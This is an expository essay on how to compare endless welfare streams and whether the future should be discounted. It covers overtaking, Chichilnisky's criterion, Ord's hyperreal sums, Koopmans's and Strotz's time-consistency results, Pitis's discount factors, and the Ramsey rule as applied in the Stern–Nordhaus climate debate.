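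The criterion is the counterpart in economics of the limit Blackwell studied. Jonsson and Voorneveld point out that researchers in dynamic optimisation and stochastic games had long used discount factors tending to 1. In Veinott's series, the criterion corresponds to the test at n = 0, which compares bias when gains are equal. Unlike Blackwell optimality, the criterion doesn't favour earlier rewards when gain and bias are equal, so it satisfies finite anonymity.

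The limit criterion also settles the earlier comparison between a single reward of 0.5 and a plan that alternates between gaining 1 and losing 1. The alternating plan's discounted value approaches 0.5, so the two plans tie. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) lists five conditions that hold for overtaking, for a version of overtaking that averages the running leads, and for a limit criterion of this kind. One of them is strong Pareto, which the average reward fails.

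Whether the criterion can rank two streams depends on how they are produced. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a proof by Jonsson that the criterion can compare any two streams that arise from finite Markov decision processes. For fixed policies, this follows from Blackwell's expansion. But an agent that can vary its actions with the date can produce streams that the criterion cannot rank.

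Jonsson and Voorneveld give the example of a stream that gains 1 in periods 4, 12, 48, 240, … and loses 1 in periods 6, 24, 120, 720, …. Its running total alternates between 1 and 0 in longer and longer stretches. As γ rises towards 1, the stream's discounted value keeps moving between 0.75 and 1, so we cannot rank it against a single gain of 0.9 in the first period by comparing their discounted values as γ approaches 1.

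### A separate term for the far future

Chichilnisky wanted a complete ranking with a numerical score, and she accepted unequal weights to get it. Her criterion must be sensitive to every generation's welfare and satisfy two further conditions.

The first condition is that the present must not be a dictator. The present is a dictator, in her sense, if whenever one stream ranks above another, there is some generation after which no change to either stream could reverse the ranking. Discounting violates this condition when welfare is bounded. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and plan A is ahead of plan B by one unit of discounted welfare. The generations after the 528th have a combined weight of about 0.496. Giving them the worst possible lives under A and the best possible lives under B can shift the comparison by at most twice that, which is less than one unit, so A stays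 ahead.

The second condition rules out a dictatorship of the future, in which the welfare of the first generations, for any finite number of them, could never affect the ranking. The long-run average violates this condition.

Chichilnisky satisfies both conditions by adding two terms together:

W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + … + φ(u).

The weights λ are positive and have a finite sum, as discount weights do. The term φ(u) is the level that the stream approaches in the long run, multiplied by a constant if the designer wants it to count for more or less. A change to any one generation alters the weighted sum, but changes to finitely many generations do not affect φ. She also proves that every continuous, additive criterion that meets her conditions has this form.

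On the first two test pairs, the 2s score higher than the 1s, and delaying the 1s lowers their score by λ₁, the weight of the first generation. The third pair is harder because neither stream has a limit. Chichilnisky extends φ to such streams with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that an extension exists but allows many. One extension gives both streams 1/2, so the discounted part determines the ranking and puts 1, 0, 1, 0, … first. A different extension gives that stream 0 and the other stream 1. This reverses the ranking at γ = 0.99, because the discounted part puts 1, 0, 1, 0, … ahead by only about 0.5.

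The criterion can also leave a society without a best plan. Suppose every generation lives at 0.8 beside a damaged forest. One generation can replant it, but must live at 0 to do so, and everyone after that lives at 0.9. The table shows how replanting affects the score at γ = 0.8.

| Generation that replants | Change in discounted sum | Change in long-run term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.400 | +0.1 | −0.300 |
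| 10th | −0.054 | +0.1 | +0.046 |
| 20th | −0.006 | +0.1 | +0.094 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replanting later always scores higher, because discounting shrinks the cost while the long-run benefit stays the same. But never replanting loses that benefit altogether, so no date is best, for the same reason that no year was best for cashing the fund.

*What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) reports that an economy living off a renewable resource has an optimal plan if and only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. In the forest example, giving generation t a weight of 1/t² makes the rate fall this way, and the 17th generation is then the best one to replant. With these weights, the later generations together eventually count for enough to make further delay a loss.

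Under such a falling rate, the optimal plan approaches the highest level of welfare that the resource can support forever. Chichilnisky uses this to answer the objection that her second term matters only in an endless world. If planners weight a finite number of generations equally, their best plans stay near that level for longer as the number of generations grows. A planner with a constant discount rate settles at a lower level of welfare, with less of the resource left.

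Even so, the criterion does little for any particular later generation. With constant discounting at γ = 0.99, a headache in 500 years still has a weight of 0.0066, since the long-run term responds only to changes that affect infinitely many generations. If people knew that history would end at some date, the long-run term would be zero for every plan, leaving only the discounted sum. In *Avoiding extinction* (2009), Chichilnisky describes maximising her criterion as equivalent to maximising discounted utility with a constraint that requires long-run survival. This constraint protects strongly against extinction, but the criterion still falls well short of treating later generations equally.

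### Adding up with infinite numbers

Ord keeps the undiscounted sum but changes the number system. The hyperreal numbers include all the ordinary numbers, as well as infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any nonzero ordinary number. Each hyperreal number is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and Ord uses a stream's running totals as the sequence for its sum.

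| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |

The symbol ω (omega) names the number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … represents, which is the running total of a stream of 1s. We do arithmetic on these numbers one position at a time. Doubling every entry gives 2, 4, 6, 8, …, the running total of a stream of 2s, so that stream is worth exactly twice as much. Delaying the stream of 1s by one period changes its running total to 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and subtracting this from the original gives 1, 1, 1, 1, …, which represents the ordinary number 1. The delay therefore lowers the stream's value by exactly 1, although both values are infinite.

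The main difficulty comes from the rule that two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, so a difference in the first few entries doesn't matter. This doesn't settle whether two sequences represent the same number if they agree at the even positions and differ at the odd ones. To settle every such case, mathematicians use a free ultrafilter, a list of the large sets that includes exactly one of each set and its complement. Any set that contains a large set must also be large, and so must the overlap of two large sets.

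These requirements don't determine whether the odd or the even positions are large, and the answer can change how two streams compare. The running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … are 1, 1, 2, 2, …, and those of 0, 1, 0, 1, … are 0, 1, 1, 2, …. The first stream is 1 ahead at odd positions and level at even ones, so it is better by 1 if the odd positions are large and equally good if the even positions are. The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one.

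The choice of ultrafilter matters far more for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, because it decides whether the stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the set of odd positions is large and −ω/2 if the set of even positions is. Even then, a change to a stream usually changes the total by the same amount whichever ultrafilter we use. For example, adding 7 to one term always raises the total by exactly 7.

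Ord considers three ways to handle this dependence. The most cautious is to treat a sum as undefined if its value depends on the ultrafilter, or as infinite if it is infinite on all of them. The boldest is to adopt one ultrafilter, which gives every stream a value but makes some values arbitrary and unknowable. Ord takes a middle course and calls a claim true if it holds for every ultrafilter, false if it holds for none, and indeterminate otherwise. So 1, 0, 1, 0, … is at least as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but whether it is better is indeterminate.

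Ord also suggests averaging over the ultrafilters, on the intuition that half of them count the odd positions as large. The third pair would then differ by 1/2, as it does under the limit criterion, and 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … would equal 1/4. He has not found a satisfactory way to define this average.

Ord credits Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, with developing the idea of scoring streams with hyperreal numbers. Pivato's version gives a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and both of Chichilnisky's non-dictatorship conditions. It doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra's theorem, which concerns real-valued scores.

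The verdicts on the three test pairs are as follows.

| Criterion | 1, 1, 1, … or 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … or 0, 1, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Long-run average | 2s better | Tie | Tie |
| Overtaking and catching-up | 2s better | No delay better | First better (unranked if the lead must stay above zero) |
| Limit of discounting | 2s better | No delay better, by 1 | First better, by 1/2 |
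| Chichilnisky's criterion | 2s better | No delay better, by λ₁ | Depends on the choice of φ |
| Hyperreal sum, one ultrafilter | 2s better, by ω | No delay better, by 1 | First better by 1, or a tie |
| Hyperreal sum, all ultrafilters | 2s better, by ω | No delay better, by 1 | First at least as good |

### Do these tools remove a reason to discount?

Ord claims that hyperreal sums undermine the common argument that welfare must be discounted because infinite totals cannot otherwise be compared. He is right about ranking streams, but this doesn't require hyperreal numbers. In 1965, the overtaking criterion already ranked an endless stream of 2s above an endless stream of 1s while treating any two generations alike. Ord acknowledges that his approach gives the same partial ranking as strict overtaking if we count only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, and that overtaking is simpler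 if we only want a ranking.

Hyperreal sums are more useful than ordinary infinity when outcomes are uncertain, because we can multiply them by probabilities. With ordinary infinity, a one-in-a-billion chance of 1 unit a year for ever is worth as much as a guarantee of it. With hyperreal numbers it is worth ω/1,000,000,000, a billionth of the guarantee. But this is still infinite, so an agent would give up any guaranteed finite benefit for the gamble. Ord accepts that his theory has this consequence, which philosophers call fanaticism. He notes that very large finite stakes raise similar problems, and suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand of people. Resisting such gambles therefore remains a reason to discount, though Ord's complaint about how discounting affects finite choices still applies.

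Hyperreal numbers don't help with the fund that pays more every year either, since every plan for cashing it already has a finite value. Ord says he is not trying to solve problems of infinite choice.

An economist might answer that the future is not endless, because extinction is possible. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) studies discounting for this risk. If the risk is known and constant, and welfare is bounded, the expected total is finite. Ord points out that this may fail if we don't know the risk. Suppose the yearly hazard rate for extinction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. Rates from 0.1% to 1% contribute about 230 years to the expected length of the future. Rates from 0.01% to 0.1% are a tenth as likely, but the future would last about ten times as long, so they contribute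 another 230 years. Each further tenfold step down adds the same amount, so the expected length is infinite even though the future is certain to be finite.

A reader of Ord's summary of the paper pointed out that hyperreal values violate the continuity axiom, which the standard justification for maximising expected value relies on. The axiom implies that no outcome is infinitely better than another. Ord replied that the axiom is false in these cases and that he expects there is another justification, but that this would need careful checking.

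### Dependence on order

Unlike a finite sum, the comparisons of endless streams described here depend on the order of the terms. Moving the 1s in 1, 0, 1, 0, … forward to make 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … raises the hyperreal value from about ω/2 to about 2ω/3. Ord regards this as a drawback of strong Pareto, since a ranking that satisfies it cannot be indifferent to all infinite reorderings. The same principle explains why delaying 1, 2, 3, … by one period lowers the value by an infinite amount, ω, since the resulting stream, 0, 1, 2, …, gives every generation one unit less.

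In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a largely favourable response from 2026, Schmied argues that these consequences all arise because treating all reorderings as equal amounts to judging size by whether we can pair off the members of two collections. By that method, infinity plus one is no larger than infinity, so we have to give up the method if we want one more happy person to matter in an infinite world. Schmied is unsure how often real actions reorder infinitely many things.

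A comment on Schmied's post gives a more troubling case. If the set of even positions is large, the streams 1, −1, 2, −2, … and −1, 1, −2, 2, … tie, because both running totals return to zero at every even position. Adding a first period in which nothing happens to both streams turns this tie into an infinite difference. With the extra 0 in front, the running totals at even positions become 1, 2, 3, … and −1, −2, −3, …, so the streams are worth ω/2 and −ω/2.

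This is a strong reason not to adopt a single ultrafilter, and Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026), a short notice of Ord's proposal, adds that nothing determines which one to choose. Ord's middle course is less vulnerable to the first objection because, with or without the extra 0, it implies that the first stream is at least as good and that it is indeterminate whether it is better.

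Another comment on the post objects that we might improve a world by making everyone worse off and moving people around. Suppose one person in four lives at 2 and the others at 0. Everyone then loses something, leaving the fortunate at 1.5 and the others at −0.1, but moving people puts the fortunate in every second position instead of every fourth. This rearrangement is possible because there are infinitely many of both. The average per position rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so overtaking, the limit criterion and hyperreal sums all rank the new world higher. The objection has much more force if we compare the two worlds person by person than if we compare them period by period.

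The expected value of a gamble can also depend on the order in which we add its outcomes. Suppose a gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value. If we add these contributions one prize at a time, the total is ω. But if we go through all the whole-number payoffs in order, most of which have probability zero, the total is only about log₂ ω, a much smaller infinite number. Ord suggests arranging the outcomes by probability instead, but he has not worked this out fully.

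A plan that starts today has a natural first term and a natural order in time. Locations in space have neither, so to add up welfare across an infinite universe, Ord has to start from some point and work outwards, and the result can depend on the point he chooses.

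## Does rationality require a constant discount rate?

The overtaking criterion and its relatives rank many endless futures without a discount factor, so comparing those futures doesn't require discounting. Rationality might still require discounting at a constant rate, but showing this would take two separate arguments, one that a rational agent must give later rewards less weight and another that an agent which does so must use a constant rate. Economists call constant-rate discounting exponential or geometric.

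The constant discount rate entered economics as a simplification. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937, and *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes his comment on the "arbitrariness of these assumptions". A constant rate describes people poorly, and *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) lists many experiments whose subjects did not discount at one. But people could be making a mistake, so the experiments don't settle what rationality requires.

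### Koopmans's postulates

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Koopmans looked for basic conditions on a ranking of endless consumption streams that would imply a preference for having good things sooner. He started from a score S for whole streams. In the table, which follows HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a and b are first-period consumption levels, x and y are streams, and (a, x) is the stream that starts with a and continues with x.

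| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | If x is close to y, S(x) is close to S(y) | Small changes never make the score jump |
| Sensitivity | S(a, x) ≠ S(b, x) for some a, b and x | The first period can make a difference |
| Non-complementarity | If S(a, x) ≥ S(b, x), then S(a, y) ≥ S(b, y), and likewise with the first period fixed | The ranking of first-period levels doesn't depend on what follows, or the reverse |
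| Stationarity | S(a, x) ≥ S(a, y) exactly when S(x) ≥ S(y) | Delaying two streams behind the same first period doesn't change their ranking |
| Boundedness | S(w) ≤ S(x) ≤ S(z) for some w and z, whatever x is | Some stream is worst and some stream is best |

From such postulates Koopmans derived impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs". A discounted sum needs a stronger kind of independence. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state it as

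(a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) exactly when (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y),

where ≽ means "at least as good as". The trade-off between today and tomorrow must not depend on anything later. This is a real restriction. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. If the third dinner is pizza, the diner wants pizza and then pasta on the first two evenings. If the third is pasta, the diner wants them the other way round.

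With independence, the score becomes a sum with a separate function for each period, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …. Stationarity then links the functions. Putting the same first period in front of two streams means that u₂, u₃, … now score the levels that u₁, u₂, … scored before, and the ranking must stay the same. Two such sums always agree only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from an added constant. So u₂ is ρ times u₁, u₃ is ρ times u₂, and the score is

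u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

Stationarity therefore requires the exponential form but allows ρ to be 1 or even 2. That is why *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) has to add impatience as a separate axiom when there are finitely many periods.

Over an endless future, continuity and sensitivity together rule out a ρ of 1 or more. Suppose that ρ is 1 and that utility equals consumption. A stream of 0.001 for ever is then better than one unit now and nothing afterwards, because its running total passes 1 after a thousand periods. The same is true of a stream of 0.000001 for ever, whose total passes 1 after a million periods. Such streams can be as close as we like to the stream of zeros, so by continuity the stream of zeros is at least as good as one unit now, which contradicts sensitivity. A ρ above 1 leads to the same contradiction,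 because the running totals pass 1 even sooner.

HET Website treats sensitivity as an ethical condition, because without discounting a planner could ruin one generation to give every later one a tiny gain. It concludes that we must either discount or count all generations equally, in which case no single generation counts. The overtaking criterion is a counterexample to the last step. It weights all generations equally, yet a loss to any one of them makes a stream worse. On streams that eventually stay at one level, it ranks every pair, satisfies sensitivity, independence and stationarity, and fails only continuity among the conditions used in this derivation.

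Overtaking permits sacrificing one generation for tiny but endless gains, and so does discounting if ρ is high enough. At ρ = 0.9999, a permanent gain of 0.001 per period is worth 10 units and outweighs the loss of one unit now. The objection to this is a moral one about how much to sacrifice, and a planner who makes the sacrifice isn't being inconsistent.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also found that Koopmans's conditions require utility to be bounded, which Koopmans had not intended. They fix this with a condition called tail robustness, under which a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences. That is reasonable for a consumer planning a budget, but someone who thinks the remote future matters as much as the present has no reason to accept it.

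### Plans that the agent abandons

Time consistency is whether an agent will still want to follow today's plan when its later steps arrive, whereas stationarity concerns choices made on the same day. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, weights each date only by how far away it is, and keeps reconsidering the plan. Strotz proved that the weight after a delay of t must be k^t, for some constant k, if the person is always going to confirm the original plan.

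To see why, suppose time passes in daily steps, and let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be the weights on rewards today, tomorrow, the day after and so on. Today, the agent weights rewards tomorrow and the day after in the ratio w₁ to w₂. When tomorrow comes, it weights the same two days in the ratio w₀ to w₁. It makes the same trade-off on both occasions only if w₂/w₁ equals w₁/w₀. The same argument applies to every later pair of days, so the ratio of each weight to the one before it must equal a single number, γ.

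Hyperbolic discounting, a popular alternative for describing people's choices, gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + κd). Lattimore and Hutter describe a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. The table treats each dollar as one unit of reward and sets κ to 0.2 a day.

| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Preferred |
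|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Tie |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | $100 |

The preference reverses five days before the first payment. Any κ above 0.1 produces a reversal at some point. With geometric discounting, the agent takes the larger sum if and only if 110γ exceeds 100, however far away the two payments are.

An agent with inconsistent preferences over time can put off a reward forever. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but only once. If the agent weights the current step and the next equally and ignores the rest, it prefers to wait one step for 2/3. At the next step it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it keeps waiting in this way without ever collecting anything. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 plans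 to take the third reward and does so. Lattimore and Hutter observe that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, like the first agent, but that this seems to do little harm, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

Strotz found "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences conflict with those of their later self, provided that the person takes the conflict into account. The person can remove the later choice, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those the later self will carry out. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that knows its discount function is inconsistent has a rational policy of the second kind. They find this policy by treating the agent at different times as players in a game. They also show that almost consistent discounting causes only small losses, so rounding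 errors in γ do little harm.

### Weights fixed to dates

Strotz's theorem applies when the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is from the present. Strotz uses the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he weights that pleasure by how many weeks away it is, the weight changes as the day approaches, but if he weights it because the date is his birthday, the weight stays the same.

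Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent is time consistent exactly when the weights it uses at any later time are proportional to its original weights on the remaining dates. Weights fixed to dates meet this condition whatever their shape. For example, an agent that values all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores everything afterwards is consistent, but an agent that always looks 1,000 steps ahead may not be. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* describes almost every alternative to a constant rate as inconsistent, but that holds only for sliding weights.

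In the damaged forest example from Chichilnisky's criterion, with a weight of 1/t² on generation t, the best plan was for the 17th generation to replant. If every generation keeps these weights, the 17th will agree that it should replant. If each generation instead counts itself as number 1, each wants the replanting to happen 16 generations later, and nobody ever replants unless some generation foresees that later ones will keep postponing it too.

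Fixed weights can also make an agent more patient with age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the horizon for such weights. With weights of 1/t², an agent at step t has to look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight, which is about 990 steps at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000. These weights are mostly of theoretical interest, and some proofs exclude them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on a learning agent to consistent weights of any shape that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, which excludes 1/t².

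With this freedom, the starting date matters. An agent at step 1 gives the next step a quarter of the present step's weight, while an agent at step 100 gives it 98%. Two agents with identical rules, switched on at different times, would weigh the same pair of dates differently. The forest plan can succeed only if each generation adopts the weights of whichever generation drew it up.

### A discount factor that can exceed 1

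Koopmans's streams contain no chance and no further decisions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what rationality requires of an agent whose actions affect what happens next. The agent ranks prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, along with lotteries over prospects. There are seven axioms:

1. Asymmetry: if p is better than q, q is not better than p.
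2. Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
3. Independence: mixing p and q with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, preserves a strict preference between them.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some lottery between p and r is better than q and some other one is worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
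6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks policies for the steps after an action in the same way before and after choosing that action.
7. Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The first four axioms are standard in decision theory and give every prospect a utility, fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Dynamic consistency means that utilities before and after the action rank all later policies identically, including lotteries over them. One must therefore be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

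U(s, a, then Π) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (average utility of following Π from the next state).

Here Π is the later policy, the constant r acts as a reward, and the multiplier Γ acts as a discount factor. The argument allows Γ to vary with the state and action.

Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever, on a high, middle or low path. The agent can step down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying for ever has a utility of 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle one and 100 on the low one. From the middle path, going down has a utility of 80 if the agent does it at once and 70 if it waits one step first. From the high path, going all the way down has a utility of 70 if the agent starts at once and 60 if it waits one step first.

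A model with γ fixed at 0.9 cannot match these numbers. Its reward for a step must be −2 on the middle path, because 70 = −2 + 0.9 × 80, and −3 on the high path, because 60 = −3 + 0.9 × 70. Staying for ever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which is the wrong order. The same reversal occurs at every fixed γ below 1. The numbers fit if staying on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and staying on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875.

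The factor can even be above 1. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which it goes down for a utility of 80. If the reward is still 25 and Γ is 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

which gives U = 182.5. It is finite because U on the right is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The agent would have unbounded utility if it stayed up for ever, but the chance of that is zero. If it tripped only a tenth of the time, the multiplier would be 1.08 and the sum would diverge, in violation of horizon continuity. The axioms therefore require discounting in the long run without requiring it at each step.

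Earlier work by Richard Meyer and by Epstein (1983), who extended Koopmans's postulates to risky choices, limited the discount factor to at most 1. Their argument assumes that every imaginable sequence of states and actions has a bounded utility. Repeating one action with a factor above 1 would multiply differences in utility without limit, contradicting that assumption. Pitis replies that a rational agent doesn't need preferences about sequences that can't happen. One example is a chess game in which White makes the same opening move every turn.

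Pitis proves that, for any fixed γ from 0 up to but not including 1, rewards can be chosen so that the model gives the correct optimal policy and the correct values for it. At γ = 0, for instance, the designer can set each reward equal to the whole utility of taking that action and then acting optimally. An observer therefore cannot infer a unique discount factor from behaviour that is always optimal. The fixed-γ model may rank inferior policies wrongly, as it does in the cliff example, and Pitis regards this as potentially serious because a real agent may never find the best policy.

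*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, reaches a similar formula by adding one condition to the standard axioms for choice under risk. At γ = 0.9, the agent must be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives a 10/19 chance of a particular transition followed by future A, and a 9/19 chance of future B without the transition. The second swaps A and B. The transition therefore shrinks the difference in value between A and B to 90% of its size. The factor may differ between transitions, so a constant rate is an extra assumption here too.

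### Unknown rates

A curve that isn't exponential can also result from averaging exponential curves. An agent that discounts only for survival, at a known hazard rate λ, gives time t a weight of e^(−λt). Peter Sozou showed in 1998 what happens if λ is unknown. If smaller values are more likely, with probability density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ), the average chance of survival is

∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt),

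where λ runs from 0 to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve.

But it need not lead to the reversal with the $100 and the $110. Each day that the agent survives is evidence that the hazard is low. After 30 days, an agent that started with κ = 0.2 should have lowered κ to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.029. The $110 due the next day is then worth about $106.90, so the agent still prefers it to $100. The reversal occurs only if the agent ignores what it has learned and starts each day with the original curve.

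Economists use a similar average for uncertain returns on investment. Martin Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that we should average the weights rather than the rates. The table assumes the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year, compounded continuously.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
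|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 49.7% | 70.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 0.09% | 18.4% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 1.8% | practically none | 0.9% | 1.2% |

After a century, the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average weight, so the effective rate falls towards 1%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give a weight of 1.8% at 100 years, a tenth of the correct average weight.

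Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that averaging future values instead gives the opposite result. Suppose a project costs £1 now and pays £10 in 100 years. With Weitzman's weights, the £10 is worth £1.84 today, so the project looks worthwhile. But £1 in the bank would grow to £2.72 at 1% or £1,097 at 7%, an average of £550, so the project looks far worse than the bank. This second calculation implies a rate of 6.3% at 100 years, rising towards 7% over longer periods.

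Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in a joint 2010 paper. The average of £550 adds up pounds that are worth very different amounts to the people who receive them. If people can save freely at the going return, they will save until £1 now is worth the same to them as an extra £1,097 in a century in the 7% case, or an extra £2.72 in the 1% case. The banked pound is therefore worth £1 today in both cases. The project's £10 is worth £3.68 today in the 1% case and about a penny in the 7% case, which again averages £1.84. These figures assume that a pound today is equally valuable in both cases. If it isn't, the probabilities need adjusting, but the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

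The discount rate falls because we are uncertain about returns on money, which is compatible with giving everyone's welfare equal weight. Averaging the rates of people who disagree about pure time preference involves the same arithmetic but raises other problems. In the long run, the falling rate approaches the lowest rate included in the average. If the candidates were 3% and 7%, it would approach 3%. If they were 0% and 7% and equally likely, it would approach zero, and the weight on future benefits would never drop below one half.

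Agents can discount the future very differently and still be consistent. An agent with γ = 0.5, one with γ = 0.9999 and one that weights every step of a fixed lifetime equally will all carry out the plans they make. Consistency strictly constrains the shape of discounting only when the weights depend on how far an outcome is from the present, and even then it doesn't determine how much a headache in 500 years should count.

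## Is it wrong to give later welfare less weight?

How much a later person's welfare should count is an ethical question, since consistency doesn't settle it. Economists have argued about it mostly when discussing the social discount rate, the rate at which a public body reduces the value of future costs and benefits. This rate combines a judgement about welfare with a forecast of wealth, and many people who disagree about the rate agree on either the judgement or the forecast.

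### The Ramsey rule

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published the standard formula in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate for consumption, which includes everything people use, from food to health care, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as its owner gets richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the consumption, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later.

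To see where the formula comes from, suppose consumption grows at a steady rate g, compounded continuously. After t years it is e^(gt) times its present level, so an extra pound adds e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today. A planner with pure time preference also multiplies that welfare by e^(−δt). The total weight on the pound is therefore e^(−(δ+ηg)t), which falls at the rate δ + ηg.

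With a δ of 0, an η of 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate on consumption is 2%. People 35 years from now will be twice as rich, so the planner counts a pound of theirs as worth half a pound today, while giving their welfare full weight. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year and η were 2, the rate would be −2%, and a pound lost in 35 years would count as much as two pounds lost today. The term ηg gives a pound more weight when it goes to poorer people, whenever they live, whereas a positive δ adds weight to the welfare of people who live earlier, even if they are richer.

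The choice of η is also partly moral, because it expresses how much a planner minds inequality. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the UK Treasury, recommends the same value of 1.25 for comparing people at different times and for comparing rich and poor people today. At that value, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. Unlike η, δ gives equally rich people different weights if they live at different times.

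### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the UK government and called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of the climate, argued for smaller cuts at first. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, traces the disagreement mainly to discounting. Stern set δ, the discount rate on later welfare, at 0.1% a year, and Nordhaus set it at 1.5%.

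Stern's other figures are usually given as an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, and Nordhaus's as an η of 2 and growth of 2%. The table shows the present value of 1 million of damage 100 years from now, first with each economist's own figures and then with their values of δ swapped.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 247,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 61,000 |
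| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 17,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4,100 |

The two rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. About a third of that, 1.4 points, comes from δ, and the other 2.7 points come from η and g together. Because the rates compound, Nordhaus's δ reduces the value of the damage by a factor of about 4 relative to Stern's, and his η and g reduce it by a further factor of 15, so his final figure is 60 times smaller.

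Even if the two economists had agreed that later welfare counts almost in full, they would still have valued the damage very differently, partly because they forecast different rates of growth and partly because they disagreed about how much a planner should favour the poor. Favouring the poor works against later generations here because both economists expected them to be richer.

### Why a date might not be a reason

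Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher, held that, from an impartial point of view, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. His contemporary, the economist Arthur Pigou, thought people undervalue their own future pleasures because their "telescopic faculty" is faulty.

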